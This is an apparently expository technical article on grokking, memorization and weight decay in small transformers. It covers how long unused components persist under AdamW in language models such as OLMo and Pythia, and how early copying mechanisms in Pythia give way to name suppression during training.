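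| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The rotation mechanism thus formed well before the network generalized. Even before cleanup, deleting everything except the five frequencies would have improved the network's answers on held-out pairs, because the memorizing components were adding wrong scores there. The excluded loss also rose throughout circuit formation, so the memorizing components were already becoming less able to answer the training pairs on their own. That loss had leveled off by the time of cleanup, which mainly removed interference on the held-out pairs.

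Memorization is a transient mechanism here, although the behavior it first produced, correct answers to the training pairs, never lapsed.

The sum of the squared weights fell slowly during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drove both phases. Without weight decay, the network did not grok and the excluded loss never rose. Networks still grokked when dropout replaced weight decay, but not when a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did. All five networks finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but the length of the later phases varied with the random seed.

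### What is left in the finished network

The finished network contains two things that the rotation algorithm does not need. Its embedding has six strong frequencies, but the later parts of the network make significant use of only five. Its logits also contain many weak components outside those five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted all of these, the loss on held-out pairs fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. In the other four networks, the same deletion lowered the loss by 70% to 74%.

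These percentages are for a loss that was already tiny. If all 112 wrong answers had equal scores, the correct answer would lead them by about 20.0 points before the deletion and 21.2 after it, so the weak components would have reduced its lead by about 1.2 points.

Both leftovers may be remains of the early memorization, but each has other possible explanations. The sixth frequency might come from the random starting weights and never have affected the output. It might have belonged to a sixth circle that the later layers once used, which would make it a vestige of the general mechanism rather than of memorization. Or it might still have a small effect, such as helping with a few training pairs.

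Weight decay makes the first two possibilities less likely, since at this strength it should have shrunk an unused pattern almost to nothing within 40,000 epochs. But it is also hard to find a current use for the sixth frequency, because deleting any single frequency other than the five from the logits did no harm. One could find out whether the sixth frequency is useful now, or was earlier, by removing it from the embedding at a series of checkpoints and measuring the loss on training and held-out pairs separately.

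The weak components in the logits may be by-products of rotation itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyzed a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. They proved that even an ideal set of neurons gives some credit to two wrong answers. For inputs x and y and a modulus p, the score of answer j is proportional to

−1 + (p/2) · [j = x + y] + (p/4) · [j = 2x] + (p/4) · [j = 2y]

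where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the correct answer 14 scores 10.5. The wrong answers 10 and 18 score 4.75 each, and all the others score −1. If the transformer produces similar false peaks, they lie among the components that Nanda and colleagues deleted, and removing them would lower the loss even in a network that had never memorized anything.

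The proof assumes neurons that square their input. With ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero, He and colleagues observed another by-product, in which a neuron that starts with one frequency also picks up small amounts of its multiples, such as three and five times that frequency. They showed that the push toward the r-th multiple is weaker by a factor on the order of r².

Some of Nanda's other networks support the by-product explanation. Those trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalized immediately, so they had no separate memorization phase to leave anything behind. Yet rotation at their main frequencies still left between 1% and 4% of the variance in the logits unexplained in three of these networks and 36% in a fourth, compared with 5% in the main network. Unexplained variance is only a rough guide to harm, because a component can be large and harmless.

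Networks trained on other tasks keep a similar remainder. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network to combine rearrangements of five objects, and found that it multiplied matrices the way the addition network combined rotations. The network relied on two families of matrices, and keeping only the part of the logits that came from them lowered the loss on held-out examples by 70%.

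If the weak components do come from memorization, they could be either a vestige or an equilibrium residue. Deleting them should make the network less confident on the training pairs if they are a residue, but not if they are a vestige. The 70% figure is not evidence for either case, because it covers only held-out pairs.

### Frequencies that die out

Many frequencies that disappear during training had nothing to do with memorization. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked every frequency in the embeddings of small modular addition networks in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. A random embedding contains all possible frequencies at roughly similar strengths. By the end of training, three to five had formed clear circles and the rest had shrunk almost to zero.

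Frequencies that started out strong were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate over repeated runs. The researchers confirmed that the relationship was causal by changing the strength of one frequency before training. If they made it much stronger than the others, it survived nearly every time, and if they made it much weaker, it rarely did. A simple classifier that used each frequency's initial strength and its rate of growth over the first few steps predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. But the outcome was not fully fixed at the start, because some networks revived frequencies that the researchers had set close to zero.

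A random embedding contains a circle for every frequency before the later layers can use any of them, so a frequency that disappears during training is not necessarily a transient mechanism. A faint trace of it in the trained network could be left over from the starting weights.

He and colleagues found the same kind of competition inside individual neurons. Each neuron begins with a mixture of frequencies, and the one that comes to dominate tends to start with high strength and a good match between the neuron's input and output weights. This competition also changes the account of memorization. In a network trained on 75% of the pairs with weight decay, all the frequencies in each neuron grew at first, at different speeds. The resulting mixture was a rough version of the rotation solution that happened to fit the training pairs. From about step 2,200, weight decay pruned the weaker frequencies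 while the dominant one kept growing. After about step 10,000, little loss remained to drive learning, and weight decay slowly removed what was left.

In this network, memorization consisted of extra frequencies in the same neurons, rather than a separate circuit that rotation replaced, and weight decay removed those frequencies. It isn't clear that the transformer worked the same way, because its weights shrank overall as soon as it had finished memorizing, whereas those of He's network kept growing during the first stage of generalization.

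### Why weight decay favors the general mechanism

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the removal of memorization to the size of the weights each mechanism needs, measured by their norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm.

Efficiency matters even after the network answers every training pair correctly. Larger logits lower the loss further by making the correct answers more probable, but they require larger weights, which weight decay opposes. If rotation produces larger logits than memorization for the same weight norm, training can keep the logits large with smaller weights by strengthening rotation and weakening memorization. For grokking to occur, rotation must also be slower to learn than memorization, because otherwise the network would use it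 from the start.

Rotation is not always more efficient than memorization. Memorization should become less efficient as the dataset grows, because the network must store each new training pair, while rotation handles more pairs with no extra weight. At some critical dataset size, the two should be equally efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and compared them with networks whose logits came almost entirely from rotation. The weight norm needed to produce a given logit rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed the same in the rotating ones. Efficiency also varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the rotating ones.

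The results of Nanda and colleagues mostly fit this account. Their network did not grok within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs, and it generalized immediately when trained on 60% or more. Their result for addition modulo 53, which has far fewer pairs to memorize, fits less easily, because networks generalized only after the researchers made weight decay five times as strong. According to Varma and colleagues, the strength of weight decay should affect how soon the general circuit replaces the memorizing one, but not whether it does. Perhaps those networks would have generalized at the original strength with much longer training.

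Other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, although it is slower and harder to produce. Varma and colleagues concede that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent is itself mildly biased toward efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this bias.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If efficiency determines which mechanism a network uses, a network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing when its dataset shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they call ungrokking, and tested for it by training transformers on all 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, then continuing the training on small subsets. In one set of runs, the subsets had between 390 and 1,494 pairs. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the excluded pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the training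 pairs stayed at 100%.

Networks often forget an old task when they train on a new one, but here the researchers only removed training examples. Final accuracy also changed sharply around a particular subset size, which stayed nearly the same whatever the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking occurred in many of the other tasks they tried.

Near the critical size, the two mechanisms should be about equally efficient, and the network might end up with a mixture. Its accuracy would then improve late in training but only to a middling level, a result Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six showed clear semi-grokking when training ended, including one with 83% accuracy on held-out pairs.

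Many other networks stayed at a middling accuracy for a long time before it changed. One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs before rising to 100%. The researchers suggest that it first found a fairly inefficient version of the general circuit and later a more efficient one. If so, the first version was a general mechanism that was also transient.

The starting weights also mattered. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 training pairs, while networks that had already grokked settled at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the course of training affects which circuits a network finds. On the same small datasets, networks that had already grokked always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started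 from random weights, so the latter had not found the best solution available. The amount of memorization in a finished network can therefore depend on its training history as well as its data.

### When the best solution keeps some memorization

A less efficient mechanism need not disappear completely, even after unlimited training. Varma and colleagues show this with a simple model in which each circuit has a strength w, the size of the logit it contributes. Let P be the circuit's norm when w is 1. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A circuit of strength w therefore needs a norm of w^(1/κ) · P. With G for the general circuit and M for memorization, the quantity that training minimizes is

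L = ℓ(w_G + w_M) + (α/2) · (w_G^(2/κ) · P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) · P_M²)

Here α is the strength of weight decay. The training loss ℓ depends only on the total strength, because both circuits give the same answers on the training pairs. The best solution must therefore divide this total in the cheapest way. If both circuits have some strength, moving a tiny amount from one to the other must leave the penalty unchanged, which requires

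w_G^(2/κ − 1) · P_G² = w_M^(2/κ − 1) · P_M²

When κ is less than 2, the exponent is positive, so each extra unit of strength costs more than the one before. The first trace of memorization then costs almost nothing, and it is always worth having. Solving the equation gives each circuit a strength proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2 − κ))

If κ is 1 and the general and memorizing circuits have norms of 1 and 2, their strengths are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the general circuit supplies 80% of the logit and memorization 20%. For a total strength of 1, this mixture has a squared norm of 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. The general circuit alone would have a squared norm of 1, so keeping some of the less efficient circuit reduces the penalty by a fifth. Raising κ to 1.5 reduces memorization's share to about 1.5%.

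At κ = 2, every unit of a circuit's strength adds the same amount to the weight decay penalty, so the more efficient circuit produces the whole logit. Above 2, each extra unit adds less to the penalty as a circuit grows, which again favors a single circuit. This agrees with Varma and colleagues' proof that, for any number of circuits, a single circuit produces the whole logit when κ is 2 or more, and otherwise the circuits share it in the proportions given above.

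The 20% in this example is an equilibrium residue. If an experimenter deleted it and resumed training, it would grow back, because at zero strength it still has a gradient from the training loss and almost no penalty to oppose it. Stronger weight decay would weaken both circuits but leave their shares unchanged. A network that began with only the general circuit would develop the same 20%, so the residue doesn't have to come from the original memorization. The ungrokking experiments show that memorization can grow in a network that has already generalized. Finding some memorization in a grokked network therefore doesn't show that it survived from the early phase.

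It is less certain that the model describes real networks. If κ is the number of layers, any network with two or more layers should end up with only one circuit, yet semi-grokking suggests that transformers can keep a mixture. The theorem also treats the circuits as separate, whereas memorization and rotation used the same neurons in He's network. Varma and colleagues do not claim to predict which case applies to a given network.

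Their measurements show the balance between rotation and memorization shifting gradually. In the ungrokking runs, they divided the correct answer's logit into a part from rotation and a remainder, which they attributed to memorization. The ratio of the rotation part to the remainder rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude as the number of training pairs increased. A network trained on far more pairs than the critical number should therefore keep very little memorization. However, the measure probably understates how much remains, because both mechanisms raise the correct answer's logit on training pairs and some of memorization's contribution looks like rotation.

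### Reducing the weights at zero loss

More recent theory describes the change after memorization without dividing the network into two circuits. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) considers the set of all weights that fit the training data perfectly. Once a network reaches this set, the loss gradient only keeps it there, and weight decay moves it through the set in the direction that shrinks the weight norm fastest.

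Musat's simplest example is a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, which any two weights that sum to 2 will fit. Starting at (−1, 1), the model quickly moves to about (0, 2). There it fits the training example but gives 6 for 5 + 3, because its output is twice the second number. Weight decay then moves it slowly along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 to about (1, 1), where it can add any two numbers. During this slow phase, the sum of the squared weights falls from 4 to 2.

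Musat proved the general result for squared error, in the limit of very small steps and very weak weight decay. According to Musat, concurrent work by Boursier and colleagues reached a very similar conclusion. In small networks that learned modular addition, the weight changes matched the predicted direction most closely during grokking. Musat also simulated a network whose training loss was exactly zero from the first step. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was no better than guessing for about 500 steps and perfect after about 2,000, so delayed generalization does not require further progress on the training data.

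Under this theory, a part that has no effect on the network's outputs on the training data could not survive to the end of the process, because shrinking it lowers the norm and leaves the loss at zero. A mixture like the one with κ = 1 could survive, because using both circuits gives a smaller norm than using either alone. The proof does not cover the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, because they trained it with a different loss function and much stronger weight decay.

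### Memorizing wrong labels

In ordinary grokking, rotation eventually produces the same answers that memorization did, so the two are hard to separate. *To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by giving some of the training pairs random labels. Rotation cannot produce arbitrary wrong sums, so a network that reproduces these labels must have memorized them.

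Their standard network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and added numbers modulo 97. They trained it on half of the possible pairs and corrupted 35% of the labels. Without weight decay or a similar measure, the network learned nearly all the wrong labels and still answered nearly all the held-out pairs correctly. Memorization and the general mechanism can therefore coexist without either weakening the other much.

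The two mechanisms used different neurons. To tell them apart, the researchers broke each neuron's weights down into frequencies and calculated the inverse participation ratio. For frequency components u₁, u₂ and so on, it is

IPR = Σ uᵢ⁴ / (Σ uᵢ²)²

The ratio equals 1 if a single component contains everything and 1/n if n components share it equally. In the network that had learned both the rule and the wrong labels, the neurons formed two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

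The researchers then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest ratios, the network gradually lost the wrong labels but kept its accuracy on held-out pairs and on training pairs with correct labels. When they started with the highest ratios, accuracy on held-out pairs fell and the wrong labels remained. So the neurons with low ratios stored the wrong labels, and they were not vestiges, because the network could not fit its training data without them.

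With enough weight decay, memorization became transient. The network first reached high accuracy on its training labels and the held-out pairs. Its training accuracy then dropped suddenly to about 65%, the share of labels that were correct, and it gave the true sum for the corrupted pairs. Memorizing the wrong labels had lowered the training loss, but by less than the weights needed to store them added to the weight decay penalty. Few neurons with low ratios remained at the end, because most had turned into rotating neurons. With still stronger weight decay, the network generalized but then lost everything it had learned, including rotation, as its weights shrank toward zero.

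Batch normalization suppressed the wrong labels in another way. It rescales each neuron's output and then multiplies it by a learned factor. The neurons with low ratios remained after the network stopped reproducing the wrong labels, but their factors were smaller than those of the rotating neurons. If raising these factors brought the wrong labels back without further training, the neurons would be part of a bypassed mechanism. Otherwise, they might be vestiges that had lost the stored labels, or neurons that had never stored any.

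## How long an unused part can survive weight decay

How fast weight decay shrinks an unused part depends on two settings that researchers usually publish, so readers can estimate how long the part could last in a given training run.

### The half-life of an unused weight

If a weight has no gradient, each training step only multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. After t steps, the fraction that remains is

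(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ e^(−ηλt)

The weight therefore halves every 0.693 / ηλ steps.

Nanda and colleagues trained their modular addition network with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which gives a half-life of about 693 steps. Each epoch was a single step because they used the whole training set at once. An unused weight would shrink to about 1% of its size during the 4,600 steps of cleanup, when the network lost its memorization. Training continued for another 26,000 steps, which would shrink an unused weight to 5 × 10⁻¹² of its size at the end of cleanup.

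A mechanism that runs through several layers fades faster than any one of its weights, because its strength is a product of weights. If an attention head's value and output matrices both shrink by half, its output falls to a quarter. After t steps, a mechanism with k unused matrices in a row keeps a fraction (1 − ηλ)^(kt) of its strength. In the modular addition network, information about the two input numbers passes through six matrices before reaching the logits. A mechanism with its own unused weights in all six would have a half-life of about 115 steps, and about 10⁻¹² of its strength would remain after the cleanup.

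### The same calculation for language models

Developers of language models usually raise the learning rate briefly at the start of training and then lower it. For a changing rate, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, give the remaining share of the starting weights as a product over all the steps:

(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − ηₜλ) ≈ e^(−λ(η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₜ))

The sum of the learning rates therefore matters more than the number of steps.

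A decay strength of 0.1 has become a common default for pretraining language models, according to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026). The open model OLMo-1B uses this value. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), the model's learning rate falls along a cosine curve from 0.0004 to 0.00004 over 2 trillion tokens, with about 4.2 million tokens per step. Over roughly 477,000 steps, the learning rates add up to about 105, so an unused weight would keep 0.003% of its starting size. That paper's own models stopped after the first 200 billion tokens of this schedule, when an unused weight would still have 15% of its starting size.

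Pythia's weight decay is ten times weaker, at 0.01, according to Tiexin Ding's *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026). Ding used the same value to train a new model with the Pythia-70M design for 20,000 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.001 and later fell to a tenth of that. An unused weight in that run would keep about 90% of its size. The original Pythia models trained for 143,000 steps, and with the same peak rate, an unused weight would keep 46%.

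| Training run | Steps | λ × sum of learning rates | Share of an unused weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 40,000 | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| OLMo-1B schedule, full length | 477,000 | 10.5 | 0.003% |
| OLMo-1B schedule, first 200 billion tokens | 47,700 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Pythia-70M design, original length | 143,000 | 0.79 | 46% |
| Pythia-70M design, short run | 20,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

These figures are for weights that were unused from the start. In the full OLMo-1B schedule, a weight that became unused halfway through training would keep 8% of its halfway size by the end, and one that became unused with a tenth of training left would keep 81% of its size at that point.

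In Pythia, an early mechanism could lose its function and still leave much of its weight pattern behind, unless later learning overwrote it. The remaining weights might look shrunken, but only because other weights had grown. In Tiexin Ding's run, the typical size of a weight grew from 0.021 at step 250 to 0.087 at the end, so a part that stopped learning around step 250 would end up about a quarter of the usual size even though decay had barely affected it.

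### Weights as a moving average of updates

Most developers of transformers train them with AdamW, which rescales the gradient before each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · u, where u = m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, rewrote the step as

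w ← (1 − ηλ) · w + ηλ · (−u/λ)

In this form, the weight is a moving average of past values of −u/λ. Each update's share of the average is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every later step, just as an unused weight is. The average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps, which Wang and Aitchison call the timescale.

The decay timescale for the modular addition network was 1,000 steps. By step 40,000, its weights consisted almost entirely of updates from the last few thousand steps, although the rotation mechanism had formed about 30,000 steps earlier. With decay this strong, a component lasts because training keeps rebuilding it.

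Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested whether this average describes what a language model retains. If it does, a model should do best on the batches whose updates make up the largest share of its weights. They ran finished models on their own training batches, in the order the models had seen them. The prediction matched the shape of the results with a correlation of about 0.98, but only after the researchers added a term that discounted early batches.

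They suggest that early batches fade faster because later training changes the conditions that made their updates useful. An old update can therefore remain in the weights after it stops helping, like a vestige. However, the experiment measured memory for particular batches and did not track any mechanism.

The moving average also leaves out the indirect influence of early updates on later ones. Each update depends on the weights at the time, as Bergsma, Dey and colleagues note in their work on learning rates, so an early mechanism can affect later learning even after its own updates have faded from the average.

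Researchers disagree about how the timescale should change with the size of a training run. Wang and Aitchison found that the best timescale, measured in passes through the data, stayed roughly constant as datasets grew. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuning small document-search models. *Power Lines* (2025) proposes that the timescale should be a smaller fraction of training when a model sees more tokens per weight. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) describes another recommendation, which is to keep ηλ constant as models grow. About the same share of an unused weight remains after long and short runs if the timescale is a fixed fraction of training, but less remains after longer runs if ηλ is constant.

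### The argument from persistence

The half-life suggests a way to show that a component is still being maintained. Unused parts decay, so if a part has lasted many half-lives, gradients must be maintaining it, either because it is useful or because it is a side effect of something useful.

The argument works best for the modular addition network, which was trained with strong weight decay, without layer normalization, and on every training example at every step. If the apparently unused sixth frequency in its embedding came from the random starting weights and never received a gradient, only 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it would remain. If it belonged to a mechanism that was no longer used by the end of cleanup, 5 × 10⁻¹² of it would remain. So something was probably maintaining it, unless the network stopped using it shortly before training ended.

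By the same reasoning, the weak components in the network's logits are unlikely to be a vestige of the early memorization, because 26,000 steps of weight decay would have erased it. They are better explained as an equilibrium residue or a by-product of rotation.

But a very weak gradient can be enough to maintain a part. Under AdamW, a weight holds steady when u averages −λw, which is −0.002 for a weight of 0.02 and a decay strength of 0.1. Since AdamW divides the gradient by its typical size, the average gradient needs to be only about 0.2% of that size. The gradient's absolute size hardly matters unless it is close to ε. A part can therefore persist for many half-lives while having almost no effect on the loss.

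Tiexin Ding measured how learning and decay affected the sum of the squared weights. At step 250, the tendency of updates to enlarge existing weights accounted for 93% of the total effect and decay for 2%. By step 20,000, each accounted for about half, so learning was offsetting decay across the network as a whole. Learning may not have been maintaining every part that survived, however, because an unused weight would have lost only about 10% of its size during the run.

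Weight decay can also remove useful parts, so a part's disappearance does not show that it was useless. When Doshi and colleagues used very strong decay, some networks lost even the weights that had let them generalize.

### Parts that escape decay

The first premise, that unused parts decay, fails for parameters that developers exempt from weight decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) applied weight decay to every parameter of its LLaMA-style models except the gains, the learned factors that multiply normalized values. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 also exempted its embeddings, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). An unused pattern in such a model's embeddings could last indefinitely, so the argument about the sixth frequency would fail there.

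A learning rate near zero also protects unused parts, because it multiplies the decay as well as the gradient. The developers of Llama 3 405B lowered the rate from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero over the last 40 million tokens, or about three steps. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness calculate that the model retained almost nothing from this data. Decay would also have removed almost nothing in those steps.

Some researchers also weaken the decay as training goes on. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) argues that constant decay makes a model forget too fast late in training, when it is learning from rarer patterns. If ηλ equals 1/t at step t, a weight unused since step s keeps about s/t of the size it had then. A weight that lost its use at step 10,000 would still have about 10% of that size at step 100,000.

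Normalization can preserve a part's function while its weights shrink. Some transformers rescale each query and key to a standard length before comparing them. If decay halved the query matrix of an unused head, the rescaling would undo the change, and the head would attend to the same positions as before. Its value and output matrices would still shrink, so its attention pattern could outlast its effect on the residual stream. Ordinary layer normalization does not protect a single head this way, because it rescales the whole stream, which other components keep large. Batch normalization protects single neurons when it rescales each one's output separately.

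### Parts that persist without being useful

Even when a part does have gradients, they may be only noise. A useless weight's gradient can average zero over many batches without being zero on each one, and AdamW turns this noise into updates of ordinary size. Each update adds about η² to the weight's variance, while decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of it. The two balance when the weight's typical size is

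√(η / 2λ)

With OLMo-1B's peak learning rate and decay, this is about 0.045, more than twice the typical weight early in Tiexin Ding's run. A head with no function can therefore keep weights of normal size. Decay still erases what the head once learned, because the noise replaces the old pattern with a random one. So the argument from persistence should rely on whether a specific pattern survives, such as attention to the previous token, rather than on the size of the weights.

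An unused pattern can also survive because it shares weights with a useful mechanism. Suppose head P, the previous-token head in the drinks network, marks each position with two facts about the preceding token, and a later head uses only one. Weight decay will remove the unused mark if separate weights produce it, but if the same weights produce both marks, the gradient that maintains the useful one will also maintain the other.

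Under Musat's theory of grokking, the unused mark should disappear if the network can produce the useful mark alone with smaller weights, and persist if removing the unused mark would require larger weights overall. A part that persists because removing it would require larger weights is a by-product, and its survival is not evidence that any other part uses it.

Rare inputs can be enough to maintain a useful part. Suppose a weight has a gradient on one rare kind of input and none on anything else. With OLMo-1B's settings for the running averages, a single such gradient moves the weight by about 5.8η over the following steps, as long as the gradient is well above ε. Decay takes about 2,900 steps to undo that for a weight of 0.02, so an input that appears in one in every 2,900 batches could maintain the weight.

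The constant ε makes this less likely in a large model. A single token contributes very little to a gradient averaged over 4.2 million tokens, and OLMo-1B's ε of 10⁻⁵ is a thousand times the value in the LLaMA-style runs, so rare inputs may need to be more frequent than this calculation suggests. Even so, if an apparently idle part has outlasted many half-lives, it is worth searching for rare inputs that depend on it.

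### Training without weight decay

Without weight decay, a part with no gradient keeps its value, and its survival says nothing about whether it is useful. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out which parts of a simple network never change. Their network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs and learns by plain gradient descent. They described its weights as a combination of directions that learn independently. If the training labels contain no noise, the gap between the network and the true rule along direction i shrinks as

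gapᵢ(t) = gapᵢ(0) · e^(−sᵢt)

where sᵢ measures how much the training inputs vary along that direction, and t is in suitable units. If the inputs don't vary along it at all, sᵢ is zero and the weights keep their starting value in that direction forever. Advani and Saxe call the set of all such directions the frozen subspace. A network of this kind with 100 weights and 50 training examples has at least 50 frozen directions.

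The frozen directions still affect the network's outputs on new inputs. In Advani and Saxe's model, the average error from each one is proportional to the variance of the true weights plus the variance of the starting weights. When the two variances are equal, these directions cause twice the error they would if the weights had started at zero.

In Musat's two-weight addition model, the frozen direction is the difference between the weights, because the training example fixes only their sum. Without decay, the model's answer to 5 + 3 would stay at 6. With weak decay, the difference shrinks toward zero, and the answer rises from 6 to about 7 after one half-life, about 7.5 after two, and on toward 8.

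*Minnorm training* (2018) reports the same contrast in multilayer linear networks. Under plain gradient descent, the final error depended on the size of the starting weights. Searching instead for the smallest weights that fit the data removed this dependence.

These traces of the starting weights never contributed to an earlier mechanism, so they are not vestiges. But early learning can become frozen in the same way if the training data changes. If inputs vary along some direction in the first half of training but not in the second, the network will keep whatever it learned along that direction.

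The freezing is exact only for plain gradient descent. Suppose a model has two inputs, and the first is always twice the second. Each step of plain gradient descent changes the first weight by twice as much as the second, so w₁ − 2w₂ never changes. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately and tends to move both weights by the same amount, which changes w₁ − 2w₂. Even without weight decay, AdamW can therefore gradually overwrite traces that plain gradient descent would preserve.

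Small experiments and fine-tuning often use little or no weight decay. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* used none in its main language model experiments, because decay brought no significant benefit in runs of 2,000 steps. *OLMo* (2024) also used none when training its model to follow instructions, with a learning rate that peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁶. Even with a decay strength of 0.1, an unused weight would have a half-life of about 3.5 million steps at that learning rate. An unused part that survives pretraining will therefore survive this kind of fine-tuning, unless new learning overwrites it.

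## Early mechanisms in language models: lost, kept or reused

The Pythia language models are good candidates for finding remains of early mechanisms because their weight decay is too weak to erase unused parts. The most detailed study of an early Pythia mechanism concerns a mistake the models briefly make early in training.

### An early preference for the wrong name

In the test sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The model has to rank the name that appeared once above the name that appeared twice. Dahiya and Blondin compared the logits of the two names at a series of checkpoints, so random guessing would be right half the time.

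Accuracy began near 50%, fell well below it, and later rose almost to 100%. It was lowest at step 2,000 in the models with 160 million weights (160M) and 410 million (410M), at 31.7% and 29.3%, and at step 1,000 in the 1B model, at 36.3%. Over the same period, the 160M model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

The mistake is only in which of the two names ranks higher. At the lowest point of the dip, the 160M model gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and its top choice was neither name for nearly 99% of prompts. But the dip occurred in all nine further 160M runs that Dahiya and Blondin examined, which differed in random seed, data order or starting weights.

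A small experiment by Dahiya and Blondin suggests one possible cause of Pythia's dip. They trained tiny transformers on sequences of three symbols, where the right answer was usually the last symbol. In 2% to 10% of sequences, the last symbol repeated the first, and the right answer was the middle one. All ten runs fell below chance on these exceptions at some point. A common copying rule with a rarer exception is therefore enough to produce a dip, though Pythia's may have another cause.

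### Copying first, suppression later

To find the attention heads behind the mistake, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output in turn and listed the heads whose replacement shifted the model toward the correct name. They fixed this list before testing it on new names and sentences. For the 160M model, the list contained 21 of the 144 heads.

They then replaced the outputs of all 21 heads at the end of the prompt with each head's average output on prompts where no name repeats. At step 2,000, this raised the logit difference (correct name minus repeated name) by 0.80. The same procedure raised it by 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. As a control, they repeated the procedure on 200 sets of other heads from the 160M model with similar attention and output strength, and none raised the difference by more than 0.06.

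A further test showed that the 21 heads copy names. The researchers replaced only the value vectors that these heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, using vectors from a prompt with the other name in that place. The logit of the original name fell by 2.0, and that of the substituted name rose by 2.3.

In the finished 160M model, head 9 in layer 8 (counting from zero) contributes most to the right answer. It attends from the end of the prompt to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. It gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000, 85% by step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training. Multiplying the head's output at step 2,000 by 16 did not raise accuracy above chance, so the early head was not simply a weak version of the later one.

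Dahiya and Blondin next transplanted the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model, which raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85. The difference in the finished model is +3.79, so this one head recovered 35% of the total improvement. The corresponding transplant recovered 68% in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model, whereas transplanting eight randomly chosen heads recovered at most 11%. In the 410M model, adding the final weights of eight heads that write the correct name raised the recovery to 88%. A few heads therefore accounted for much of what the early network lacked, and the rest of the network could already work with them.

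### Removed, outweighed or redirected

The activation at the second mention of the repeated name changed from harmful to helpful during training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream there, in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model, with the stream from a prompt that had a different name in that position. At step 2,000, this raised the logit difference by 0.953, enough to make the model prefer the correct name on average. The same replacement at the end of training lowered the difference by 4.123, and the model then preferred the wrong name. A random vector of the same length had almost the same effects, so they come from removing the original information. The harm at the end of training makes sense because the suppressing head attends to this position.

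Some of the information about repetition comes from the first MLP. Replacing that MLP's output with its output on a prompt without a repeated name improved early checkpoints in all five models tested, from 70M to 1.4B. In the finished 160M model, the same replacement reduced the suppressing head's attention to the second mention from 93% to 68%. The mechanism that corrects the early mistake therefore uses information that had contributed to it.

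Disrupting the first mention, by contrast, improved the logit difference by 2.152 at step 2,000 and still improved it by 2.079 at the end of training. Information from the first mention therefore continues to support the wrong name in the finished model, as it would if the early copying persisted and suppression outweighed it. But the intervention erases everything at that position, so any head that reads names from there could account for the effect, not just the original 21.

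When Dahiya and Blondin replaced those heads at later checkpoints, the benefit was much smaller and no longer consistent. A related test on the official 160M model found that the heads eventually began to contribute to the right answer. Removing the finished model's main suppressing head doesn't bring back the early mistake. The logit difference drops to 1.13, and accuracy remains at 78%.

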